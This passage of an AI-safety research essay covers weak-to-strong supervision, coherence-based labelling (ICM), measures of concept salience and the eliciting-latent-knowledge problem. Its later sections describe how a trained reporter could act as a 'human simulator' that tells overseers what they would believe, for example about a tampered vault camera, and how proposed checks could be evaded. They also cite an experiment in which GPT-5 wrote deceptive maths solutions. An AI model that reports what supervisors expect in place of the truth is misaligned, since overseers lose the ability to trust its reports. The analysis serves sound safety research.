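Labels can separate truth from human opinion only on questions that people get wrong, because the two concepts agree on all the others. If people are wrong about 10% of the questions, then according to the table, 55 correct labels would probably rule out human opinion along with 14 other candidates that differ from the truth as often. But if people supply the labels, their labels on the questions they get wrong will match their opinion and count against the truth. If they label only the questions they are sure to get right, both concepts will fit any number of labels perfectly.

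Finding the candidates first still helps, because it gives the supervisor a list of questions that the candidates answer differently. Some of these questions may be worth investigating even if that takes a lot of work. Forecasts are a useful special case, since people get many of them wrong and the correct labels can be read off from later events.

Another option is to label easy questions and hope that the concept carries over to hard ones. Even perfect labels for easy questions may not be enough alone. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles. The models got better at puzzles on average, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, though, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Canavan and colleagues tested hybrids that combine labels for easy questions with an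 unsupervised method on the hard ones.

### Four labels for one country

People can supply decisive labels when the questions concern their own opinions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label how most people in each of 13 countries would answer survey questions. They then gave a 70-billion-parameter model these labels as worked examples and tested it on other questions. The model answered 71.7% correctly, compared with 71.2% when given examples with correct labels from the survey and 63.9% with no examples. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, by about eight points in the paper's main text and about five in its detailed results.

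The method did poorly for some countries, perhaps because the pretraining data contained too little about them. For these, Mahbub and colleagues added a few correct labels in four steps:

1. Run ICM on the questions for one country.
2. Find the label that the model can predict least confidently from all the others.
3. Replace it with the correct answer, and fix that answer in place.
4. Run ICM again, so that the remaining labels adapt to the fixed one.

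They did this once in each of four parts of the data, for a total of four labels per country. The table gives test accuracy (%) for this method and two other ways of choosing the four questions, in the three countries where ICM had done worst.

| Questions chosen for labelling | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least predictable from the other labels | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Least confident answers from the prompted model | 72 | 54 | 37 |
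| Random | 61 | 54 | 42 |

The paper reports that four labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points. But it also describes the starting accuracy as roughly even, or about 50%, and the table shows a final accuracy of 70%. That would be a gain of about 20 points. Accuracy did not change significantly for the other ten countries, and all the searches used the same random seed, so luck may explain part of the difference.

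The coherence score fell in all three countries as accuracy rose, so the most coherent labels were not the correct ones. Correcting them required outside information. But the method selected questions for outside input by finding labels that fit badly with the rest, so it would never select a question where a misconception fit well.

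## Whether salience and naturalness can be defined without knowing the answer

A supervisor who lacks correct labels can select a concept for its salience or naturalness only if these properties can be measured without those labels. Burns and colleagues left the definition of salience open, and researchers use several measures that capture different parts of its meaning.

### What each measure needs

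The first four measures in the table concern the model's activations, and the other four concern how easily a researcher can get the model to express a concept.

| Measure | What the researcher computes | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along a direction | How widely the activations spread along it | Not needed |
| Variance explained by a concept | The share of the activations' total variance that the concept's labels predict | Needed |
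| Separation relative to spread | The variance between the "true" and "false" groups, divided by the variance within them | Needed |
| Probe accuracy | The share of new examples that a linear probe classifies correctly | Needed |
| Number of examples | How many labelled examples the model needs to reach a given accuracy | Needed |
| Size of the weight change | How much of the model must change to reach a given accuracy | Needed |
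| Ease of prompting | Accuracy with a short prompt | Needed |
| Description length | How many bits the pretrained model needs to encode a whole set of labels | Not needed |

Finding the first principal component doesn't require labels, although *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes using labelled examples to decide which end of the component stands for the concept. The variance along this component is different from the variance that a concept explains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, calculated the variance a concept explains by predicting each activation from the concept's known value, which requires the right value for every example.

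A researcher could instead apply the labelled measures to candidate sets of labels, right or wrong, and keep the set with the best score. This fails for probe accuracy because any direction in the activations can be used to split texts into "true" and "false", and a linear probe can reproduce those labels almost perfectly. A vast number of candidates would therefore tie at nearly 100%. Labelling every text "True" would score among the best on the number of examples, the size of the weight change and the ease of prompting, because a model can be taught to do it with a few examples, a small change to the parameters or a one-line prompt.

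Another option is to fit the probe to the model's own answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to each statement and used these answers as labels. This removes the need for correct labels, but the probe then measures how prominently the model represents its own answers, including the wrong ones.

High probe accuracy can also mislead even when the labels are correct. A probe may memorize which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard precaution, a control task that gives each type of word a random label. A probe that does equally well on the control task has probably memorized words. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model learned the concept during training. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a probe could read a simple feature of the input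 from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

### How little a model must change

Burns and colleagues suggested that drawing out a natural concept should require little change to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, out of billions, can close 95% of it. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example is often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance on a task it already understands, while teaching a model something new took orders of magnitude more information.

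Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the quantity behind the second result. Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model. A label to which the model gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits to send. Both copies then train on that label, so later labels usually become cheaper. If ℓ*ᵢ* is the cost of label *i*, *n* is the number of labels and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the average cost of a new label after training, the excess description length is

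$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

It measures how much the model learned from the labels, counting only what also helps on new examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between a model's falling loss curve and the level at which the loss settles.

The table applies the definition to three invented sets of 100 yes-or-no labels. In the second row, each of the first five labels takes 1 bit to encode, and the model then assigns probability 0.99 to every later label.

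| Labels | Total cost in bits | Cost of 100 new labels after training | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept the model already predicts with probability 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| A concept the model picks up from five examples | 6.4 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A low EDL can mean either that the model already had the concept or that there was nothing to learn. Total description length distinguishes these cases, which is one reason to prefer it as a criterion.

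Both results used correct labels to train the models and to measure success. The figures therefore support the claim that many intended concepts are readily accessible in pretrained models, but they don't give a supervisor a way to find those concepts. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so a concept that is simple for one algorithm may be less simple for another. Donoway and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate might produce a better final model while increasing the number of bits needed to encode the early labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) similarly links such code lengths to a description of the trained parameters, in a code based on which parameters the algorithm tends to produce.

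### When variance and separation disagree

Suppose a model reads a set of political statements, half of them true and half false. Along one direction in its activations, true statements average +1 and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. Along another direction, right-wing statements average +3 and left-wing ones −3, with a standard deviation of 2. For two equal groups at +*m* and −*m* with standard deviation *s*, the two measures are

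$$\text{variance}=m^2+s^2\qquad\qquad\text{separation relative to spread}=\frac{m^2}{s^2}$$

The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that divides the groups at zero, assuming that each group follows a bell curve.

| Feature | Variance | Separation relative to spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 | over 99.99% |
| Political leaning | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 / 4 = 2.25 | 93% |

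Political leaning has over 12 times the variance of truth, so the first principal component would pick out politics. Choosing by relative separation would pick out truth instead, because its relative separation is 11 times that of political leaning.

Separation seems the better measure here, but only because the competing feature is fuzzy. Now suppose that half of the statements end in an extra word, which puts them at +0.5 along a third direction and the rest at −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The variance is only 0.25, but the relative separation is 625, far higher than for truth. Superficial features like this are often clear-cut, so choosing the most sharply divided feature would often pick one of them.

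Another problem with variance is that it depends on the units. In a simple network, multiplying the activations along the truth direction by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that direction by 10 would leave the network's outputs unchanged. The variance of truth would rise from 1.04 to 104, above that of politics, while the separation would stay at 25.

Lampinen and colleagues found that variance can be misleading in trained networks too. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. The two largest principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Teaching the network the hard feature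 first narrowed the gap but did not close it. If the truth about a difficult question is harder to compute than the question's tone, ranking features by variance may put tone above truth even in a model that has learned both perfectly.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a real example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They fitted a probe to true and false statements of several kinds and calculated how much of the variance in the model's activations lay along the probe's direction. They then found the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it.

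| Type of statement | Variance along the truth direction | Greatest variance at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| City facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Negated city facts | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |

True and false statements formed separate groups in all four cases, so a probe trained on correct labels could tell them apart. But for the plain city facts and the sums, another direction had more variance than the truth direction, and for the sums it had over 30 times as much.

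### Layer, prompt, dataset and training stage

The prominence of truth also changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to plain statements about cities at each layer. From layer 4 on, it classified such statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly all the negated ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of statement. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would conclude that the model had no prominent representation of truth in general.

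Earlier researchers had often chosen the layer with the highest separation relative to spread. Poulis and colleagues found that this measure peaked at different layers for different tasks. Computing it also requires correct labels, so a supervisor without them could not use it to choose a layer.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each city fact and "Answer:" after it, the direction was almost at right angles to the original one. The question had little effect without the word "Answer". An unrelated opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also shifted the direction, though less, so some of the change came from the format rather than the request to judge correctness.

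No single direction works for every dataset, either. A probe fitted to statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did represent their truth to some extent, but differently from that of the two-city statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found that the directions for correctness on different tasks were nearly at right angles.

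Some evidence suggests that the stage of training changes what coherence measures. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* used three kinds of Qwen3 model to score the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to research questions, then compared the scores with the chatbots' positions in a public ranking. As the scoring models got larger, agreement with the ranking improved most for models with pretraining alone, less for models trained to reason and least for models trained to chat. But the ranking comes from users' votes, which reflect what people like as well as what is true.

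### Circular explanations

Suppose a label-free method finds truth in one dataset and sentiment in another. Saying that truth was more salient in the first and sentiment in the second just repeats the result if the only evidence is what the method found. If the method uses the top principal component and salience means variance, whatever it finds is the most salient by definition, because the top principal component is the direction with the most variance.

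Different measures of salience could lead to different explanations of why ICM failed to find the concept of poems that mention the sun. Wen and colleagues chose this concept because it was not salient. It is obscure to a model that is asked which poem is better, but a probe could probably detect it and a few examples would probably teach it, so it would be highly salient by either of those measures.

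Salience can explain a result only if researchers measure it separately, preferably before they run the method, and use it to predict what the method will find. Burns and colleagues came closer to a test when they trained a model on the text of chatbot replies, because they expected in advance that this would make the intended concept more salient. But they inferred the rise in salience from the better results instead of measuring it.

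### Grue and natural properties

Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked which patterns people are entitled to extend to new cases. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

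Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" has to mention a date to define "grue". But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", which is just as long and also mentions the date.

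The same thing can happen with weak supervision. Let *T* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *D* be +1 if people can check the statement and −1 if they can't. Now define a third property, *G*, as the product of the two. *G* agrees with the truth on every statement people can check and reverses it on every other statement, so any number of correct labels from people will fit *T* and *G* equally well. Since *D* × *D* is always 1,

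$$G=T\times D\qquad\text{and}\qquad T=G\times D$$

Each property is one multiplication away from the other, so the length of the formula can't show which is simpler.

A more formal approach measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that prints the labels. By a standard theorem, switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however long the list. But that amount can be hundreds of bits, while writing out 100 yes-or-no labels in full takes only 100 bits. For a list this short, the choice of language can easily determine which labels count as simplest.

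Goodman proposed that people should extend the patterns whose words have been used successfully in earlier predictions, a property he called *entrenchment*. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued instead that some properties are more natural than others whatever language people speak, and that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the most natural ones must be. He also used naturalness to explain how words get their meanings, arguing that if several interpretations fit the way people use a word, the most natural one tends to be correct. The proposal by Burns and colleagues has a similar structure, with weak labels in place of usage.

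A trained model makes the question more concrete, because researchers can investigate whether it represents *T*, *G* or both. The model's concepts in effect become the language for measuring simplicity. These concepts seem closer to entrenched categories than to Lewis's natural properties, since a language model learns them from what people have written. Entrenched categories and natural properties would coincide if something like the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Otherwise, a concept could be natural to the model because people talk about it often rather than because it describes the world well.

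### Coherence as description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* uses the pretrained model as the language and measures the length of a whole set of labels in it. Let π be a set of labels that gives the answer *aᵢ* to each question *sᵢ*. Its coherence is

$$\chi(\pi)=\sum_i\log_2 P\left(a_i\mid s_i,\ \text{the earlier questions and answers}\right)$$

χ(π) is the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability the model assigns to the labels, so the model needs −χ(π) bits to describe them. For example, a set of labels with probability ⅛ takes 3 bits. The most coherent labels are therefore the simplest, in the sense that the model can describe them in the fewest bits.

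Calculating coherence requires no correct labels, but the paper's guarantee of accuracy does. It applies to a supervisor who has *N* correct labels and chooses the set π with the highest value of

$$\text{accuracy on the }N\text{ labels}-\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here *P*(π) is the probability the model gives the set, and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The square root is a *regularizer*, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. With 100 correct labels and a 5% risk, the penalty is 0.36 for a set that takes 10 bits to describe and 0.65 for one that takes 40. If the first set is 90% accurate on the known answers and the second is 100% accurate, their scores are 0.54 and 0.35, so the supervisor would choose the simpler set despite its errors.

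The paper's main theorem concerns which probabilities *P* make the best penalty. Suppose the true answers come from some probability distribution 𝒟. If δ is very small, then with probability at least 1 − δ the accuracy of the chosen labels is at least approximately

$$A-\sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(1/\delta)}}\,\Big[H(\mathcal D)+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D\,\|\,P)\Big]$$

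*A* is the average accuracy of labels drawn from 𝒟, which is 100% if every question has a fixed answer. *H*(𝒟) is the number of bits a perfect code would need on average, and KL(𝒟‖*P*) is the number of extra bits needed because *P* differs from 𝒟. The formula follows the paper's proof; the printed theorem has the opposite sign for *H*(𝒟), which doesn't affect the choice of *P*. The guarantee is strongest when the KL term is smallest, meaning that *P* is as close as possible to the distribution of true answers. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

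The theorem also assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in the labels, which makes the second penalty small compared with the first. Suppose every question has a fixed answer, the true labels take 10 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 100. With 5,000 correct labels, the first penalty is 20 percentage points and the second is 2, so the guaranteed accuracy is 78%. If the model were a worse match and needed 20 bits for the true labels, the guarantee would fall only to 76%. The theorem therefore identifies the best *P* when the choice of *P* makes little difference to the guarantee.

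The paper acknowledges that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may not work best in practice, and it reports no direct comparison with other penalties. It also argues informally that maximizing coherence alone, without any correct labels in the score, might have the same effect, because pretraining has already put the information from earlier data into the model's probabilities. A supervisor without correct labels would have to rely on this conjecture.

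### Searching by Gibbs sampling

Like ICM, the paper's method has to search for good labels without scoring every possible set. It uses *Gibbs sampling*, a standard statistical procedure:

1. Start with any set of labels.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Ask the model for the probability of each answer to it, given the current labels of all the other questions. Raise these probabilities to the power β and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
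4. Draw a new label from the rescaled probabilities, then return to step 2.

In the long run, the procedure visits each set of labels in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β. A higher β makes it spend more time on the most coherent sets. The proof assumes that the order of the labels in the model's input doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models.

The example in the table uses invented probabilities and two false claims. The first is that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the second is that most of a healthy brain does nothing.

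| First claim | Second claim | Joint probability | Description length in bits | Share of time when β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.50 | 1.0 | 71% |
| True | True | 0.40 | 1.3 | 29% |
| False | True | 0.05 | 4.3 | under 0.1% |
| True | False | 0.05 | 4.3 | under 0.1% |

Suppose the search starts with the first claim labelled true and the second labelled false. If it picks the first claim, "false" is ten times as probable as "true" given the other label. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power (β = 4) makes "false" 10,000 times as probable, so the search almost certainly reaches the correct labels. If it picks the second claim, "true" is eight times as probable as "false", or 4,096 times after raising to the fourth power, and the search almost certainly ends up with both claims wrong. Leaving those labels would then take about 4,100 steps on average, or about a billion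 with β = 10. A high β favours the most coherent labels in the long run but can keep the search at worse ones for a very long time.

The researchers tested a faster version, which resamples many answers at once, on sets of 100 school maths questions. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. On questions outside the search, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The researchers had to draw half of the new answers using the original context, because using only the latest answers sometimes made the search collapse.

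Another experiment shows that coherence can increase in ways unrelated to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones, seeing its other answers each time. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers picked this example because the effect was especially clear, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

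### When the model's probabilities don't match the truth

If the first two probabilities in the example were swapped, the model would give 0.50 to both myths being true and 0.40 to both being false. A model might have such probabilities if its training data repeated the myths often enough. The same procedure with β = 4 would then spend 71% of its time on the wrong labels.

The paper responds that pretraining data makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, and that the model doesn't have to be right about every question. It requires the true labels to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. But a search that maximizes coherence alone will select the true labels only if they are the most coherent, not just more coherent than average. In the swapped example, the true labels take 1.32 bits and the average is 1.46, so the requirement is met, but the most coherent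 labels are still the false ones.

A simpler guarantee in the paper shows how much a poor match can cost. Let π* be the set of true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{-4\chi(\pi^*)+2\log_2 e+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 correct labels and a 5% risk, this guarantees 77% accuracy if the model needs 10 bits to describe the true labels. If it needs 60 bits, the guarantee is 50%, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The supervisor would need to know the true labels to measure their coherence and find out which case applies.

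Some evidence suggests that joint probabilities contain information about truth that individual ones don't. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately wrong but convincing solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher individual probabilities. But when it read the related solutions together, their joint probability rose more for the honest ones than for the deceptive ones. This suggests that lies can be plausible individually and still fit together badly. However, GPT-5 was instructed to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive might make its lies more consistent.

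### What would settle the dispute

Those who think that salience can be defined without the answers could test this by choosing one measure in advance and fixing the layer, the prompt and the stage of training. They would then compare the salience of truth with that of a list of rival concepts on many new datasets, including some where common opinion is wrong. They would need correct labels only to score the test. If truth was the most salient concept on almost every dataset, and label-free methods failed on the exceptions, salience would be a useful predictor. If researchers had to choose a different measure for each dataset, their choice would depend on knowing the answers.

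Poulis and colleagues found that truth did not have the most variance for sums or plain city facts, which counts against variance as a general criterion. Separation relative to spread may do better against fuzzy rivals, but a label-free version would need a way to exclude sharp superficial features. Description length seems the most promising candidate because it doesn't need correct labels and rejects arbitrary ones. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* does not test whether true labels have shorter descriptions than labels that follow rival concepts.

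Such a test should also include questions that nobody could answer when the model was trained, such as forecasts and mathematical statements proved or disproved later. On familiar questions, the truth may have a short description only because people have often written the answer down.

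## Whether a prediction of the supervisor's answers passes the same tests

If a model can describe the truth about familiar questions briefly because people have often written it down, it can probably describe people's beliefs about those questions just as briefly. A supervisor simulator, which outputs what the supervisor would say, might then have the same properties that were supposed to identify the truth.

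### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many long sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that video, the system must have worked out that the camera would be tampered with, but people who watch the video can't see the tampering.

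The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They have labels only for scenes that people can judge. Two quite different reporters fit these labels:

- The *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

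A simulator that predicts people's answers and a model that reports the truth give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly, but they differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If people mislabel any training scene, the simulator can copy the mistake and fit the labels better than the truthful model does.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since the problem exists even then. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. A weak supervisor with a 30% error rate is far above that level. However, they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely this is.

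### How the simulator does on each property

A perfect simulator never disagrees with the supervisor's labels, so it lacks the first property that Burns and colleagues listed. An imperfect one can easily have that property. For example, a model will disagree with a tired annotator if it predicts what most people would say, or what the annotator would say when rested. Without correct labels, the supervisor can see that the model disagrees but cannot tell whether it is right.

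Salience may favour a prediction of the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they are trained on human writing, but the GPT-4 models in their experiments had no particular reason to learn how a much smaller model makes mistakes. They call this difference *imitation saliency* and warn that it may have made their results too optimistic. In 2022 Burns guessed that the truth-like features in the language models of the time roughly matched what a person would call true, and that those models might have no separate feature for their own beliefs.

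Naturalness may favour the translator less as the model grows. The translator needs only a dictionary between the model's concepts and human ones, which seems simpler than the full account of human reasoning that the simulator needs. But the dictionary may grow with the model, while the account of human reasoning stays the same size.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In their example, a model tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to move, collide and decay. As the objects get larger, the patterns take more space to describe but the rules hardly change, so the simulator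 can eventually become simpler than the translator. This example depends on a wide gap between the model's concepts and human ones. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the gap is narrow and the translator's dictionary stays short.

Another proposal for separating the two was to reward reporters whose answers change with the model's internal state, because the simulator ignores everything except the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: the simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

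The negation test in CCS can't distinguish the translator from the simulator either, because popular beliefs satisfy it as well as truths do. Distinguishing them would require a more demanding kind of consistency.

### Inconsistent people and idealized ones

People contradict themselves when a question is reworded. For example, someone may accept an operation that 90% of patients survive and refuse one that kills 10%, although the risk is the same. A faithful simulator of that person would reproduce both answers, so a rewording test would expose the simulator. This is a strong argument for cross-examination, but it applies only to a simulator that reproduces the supervisor's actual answers, including the contradictions.

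A simulator could instead predict what the supervisor would say after careful thought. In the example of the hundred marked answers, suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong marks are slips that the supervisor would correct under questioning, and that the other 20 come from misconceptions that are consistent with each other.

| Rule | Agrees with the labels | Agrees with the truth | Survives questioning |
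|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| Give the supervisor's answer | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 | No |
| Give the supervisor's answer with the slips corrected | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Yes |

Questioning eliminates the second rule, which fits the labels best. Of the remaining two, the third rule, which is the supervisor's own considered opinion, fits the labels better than the truth does. A supervisor who selected for both consistency and fit would therefore choose the third rule. With a ceiling of 100%, it has a PGR of 0.33, so it would look like a partial success.

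Christiano and colleagues arrived at a similar candidate when they tried to improve the labels. They imagined one person operating the vault, trying to fool the others and then supplying the labels. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss it. Training on the operator's labels would penalize a simulator of that observer, but not a simulator of an ideal observer who checks all 100. The ideal observer and the translator give different answers only when an attack depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown effect in the transistors, which is also when a supervisor most needs the strong model's knowledge. Better-informed people would make such attacks rarer, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that human understanding could always keep up with the model's.

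A stricter test is to look for patterns across many situations. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. One harmless-looking step in the action sequence raises the chance of camera tampering to 49%. The model's estimate reflects this, but people still put the chance at 1%. After that step, the diamond looks safe in about half of the videos. The table shows how often each reporter would then give each answer.

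| Answer | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stopped the thief | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

A person who sees the diamond in the video considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and rarely suspects that both happened. The simulator's answers about the two are therefore negatively correlated because of how people reason, not because of anything in the vault. Penalizing such correlations during training would favour the translator.

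Christiano and colleagues suspect that a simulator could learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappeared. This would require information about where people's expectations are wrong, which a model only about twice as large as the human one might provide. They think some such trick probably always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they describe the argument as far from conclusive, and some consistency check might still make honest answers the easier option.

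### The cost of simulating a person

Simulation also takes computation. Even for a single question, the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude, while the translator may be able to look up something the model has already worked out. Penalizing a reporter for the computation it uses might therefore favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues find penalizing computation more promising than penalizing complexity, but they describe ways it could fail. If the model's account of the world has 10¹³ parts, answering one question may mean consulting many of them, and simulating a person could take less computation. The training questions might also be too easy for the difference in computation to matter. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because if a simulated person can't decrypt a message, the model may not be able to either.

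They also considered rewarding reporters that rely on the early stages of the model's computation, because the simulator has to wait for the finished video. A reporter could get around this by combining the two strategies and saying "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. The combined reporter can therefore answer earlier than one that waits for the truth.

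A language model that predicts human writing already has to work out what people would say, and a simulator could reuse that computation. Christiano and colleagues consider such sharing almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. If the model represents both the truth and people's opinion as directions in its activations, a linear probe can read either one with a single weighted sum, so neither takes more computation than the other.

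### Listing the features that behave like truth

Burns suggested that only a few features behave like truth, but he accepted that a search for consistency may find what people would say. He based the suggestion on what is useful to a model. Knowing whether a statement is true, and whether people would think it is, helps a model predict text, but it seldom needs to know whether Bill Gates in particular would think so unless the prompt mentions him.

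A researcher could therefore run CCS, run it again for a feature uncorrelated with the first, and continue until no more turned up. Burns usually imagined this would leave two to eight candidates, and thought even a thousand might be manageable. He expected the model's own view to be among them, because a capable model that reads a series of difficult questions with correct answers should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To do this, it needs to represent which answers are correct.

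He then suggested a way to choose among the candidates without labels. On questions that no person can answer, a feature that represents human opinion should give a probability close to 50%, while one that represents the model's own view should give a probability close to 0% or 100%. This test could work well on questions that people know they can't answer. It could even rule out a simulator of an idealized person, because such a person would recognize more of the questions that people can't answer.

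However, the test fails when people are confident and wrong. Someone who watches the rigged video has no reason to doubt that the diamond is safe, and thinking more carefully about the video would not help. A supervisor who must mark every answer right or wrong also cannot say "I don't know", so a model that learns to predict those marks may be confident about every answer.

Burns proposed another test for a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would say. A simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the activations behind its answers should help predict which answers are false. A person who is honestly mistaken doesn't know which of their answers are wrong, so the activations behind a simulation of that person may not help predict the errors. The test therefore might not detect a simulation of a sincere supervisor.

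### Which mistakes students copy

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students trained with ordinary fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they had evidently copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger students have more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded them for doing so. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

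A simplified case shows why this difficulty helps. Let *t*, *w* and *s* be the true answers, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers to a large set of questions, each written as a list of numbers. The student can give only answers that are weighted sums of its features, and training finds the ones closest to *w*. If the true answers are also a weighted sum of those features, then *w* − *s* is at right angles to *s* − *t*, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

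$$\lVert s-t\rVert^2=\lVert w-t\rVert^2-\lVert w-s\rVert^2$$

The student's squared error equals the supervisor's squared error minus the part of the supervisor's answers that the student couldn't fit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student fails to fit 0.20, the student's error is 0.10. A student that can fit everything has the same error as the supervisor, 0.30. In this simple case, the student improves on its supervisor only because it can't fit all of the supervisor's mistakes. A model that has learned to predict people in detail would fit more of those mistakes, so it would improve less.

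Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added random errors to labels whose other mistakes the student could reproduce exactly. The student reproduced the predictable mistakes but not the random errors, so it did about as well as the supervisor had before the random errors were added.

Another experiment changed the same number of correct labels in different ways. Students overfitted much faster to wrong labels on the longest questions than to a weak model's mistakes. When the wrong labels were random, accuracy often improved throughout training.

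The most extreme experiment put the supervisor's answer in every question. The students imitated the supervisor almost completely, and the average PGR fell almost to zero. The confidence loss helped only a little on average, although several tasks still showed a clear benefit. A real strong model would have to predict the supervisor's answer instead of reading it in the question, but of these experiments, this one is the closest to testing a student that can simulate its supervisor perfectly.

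### Models that know more than they say

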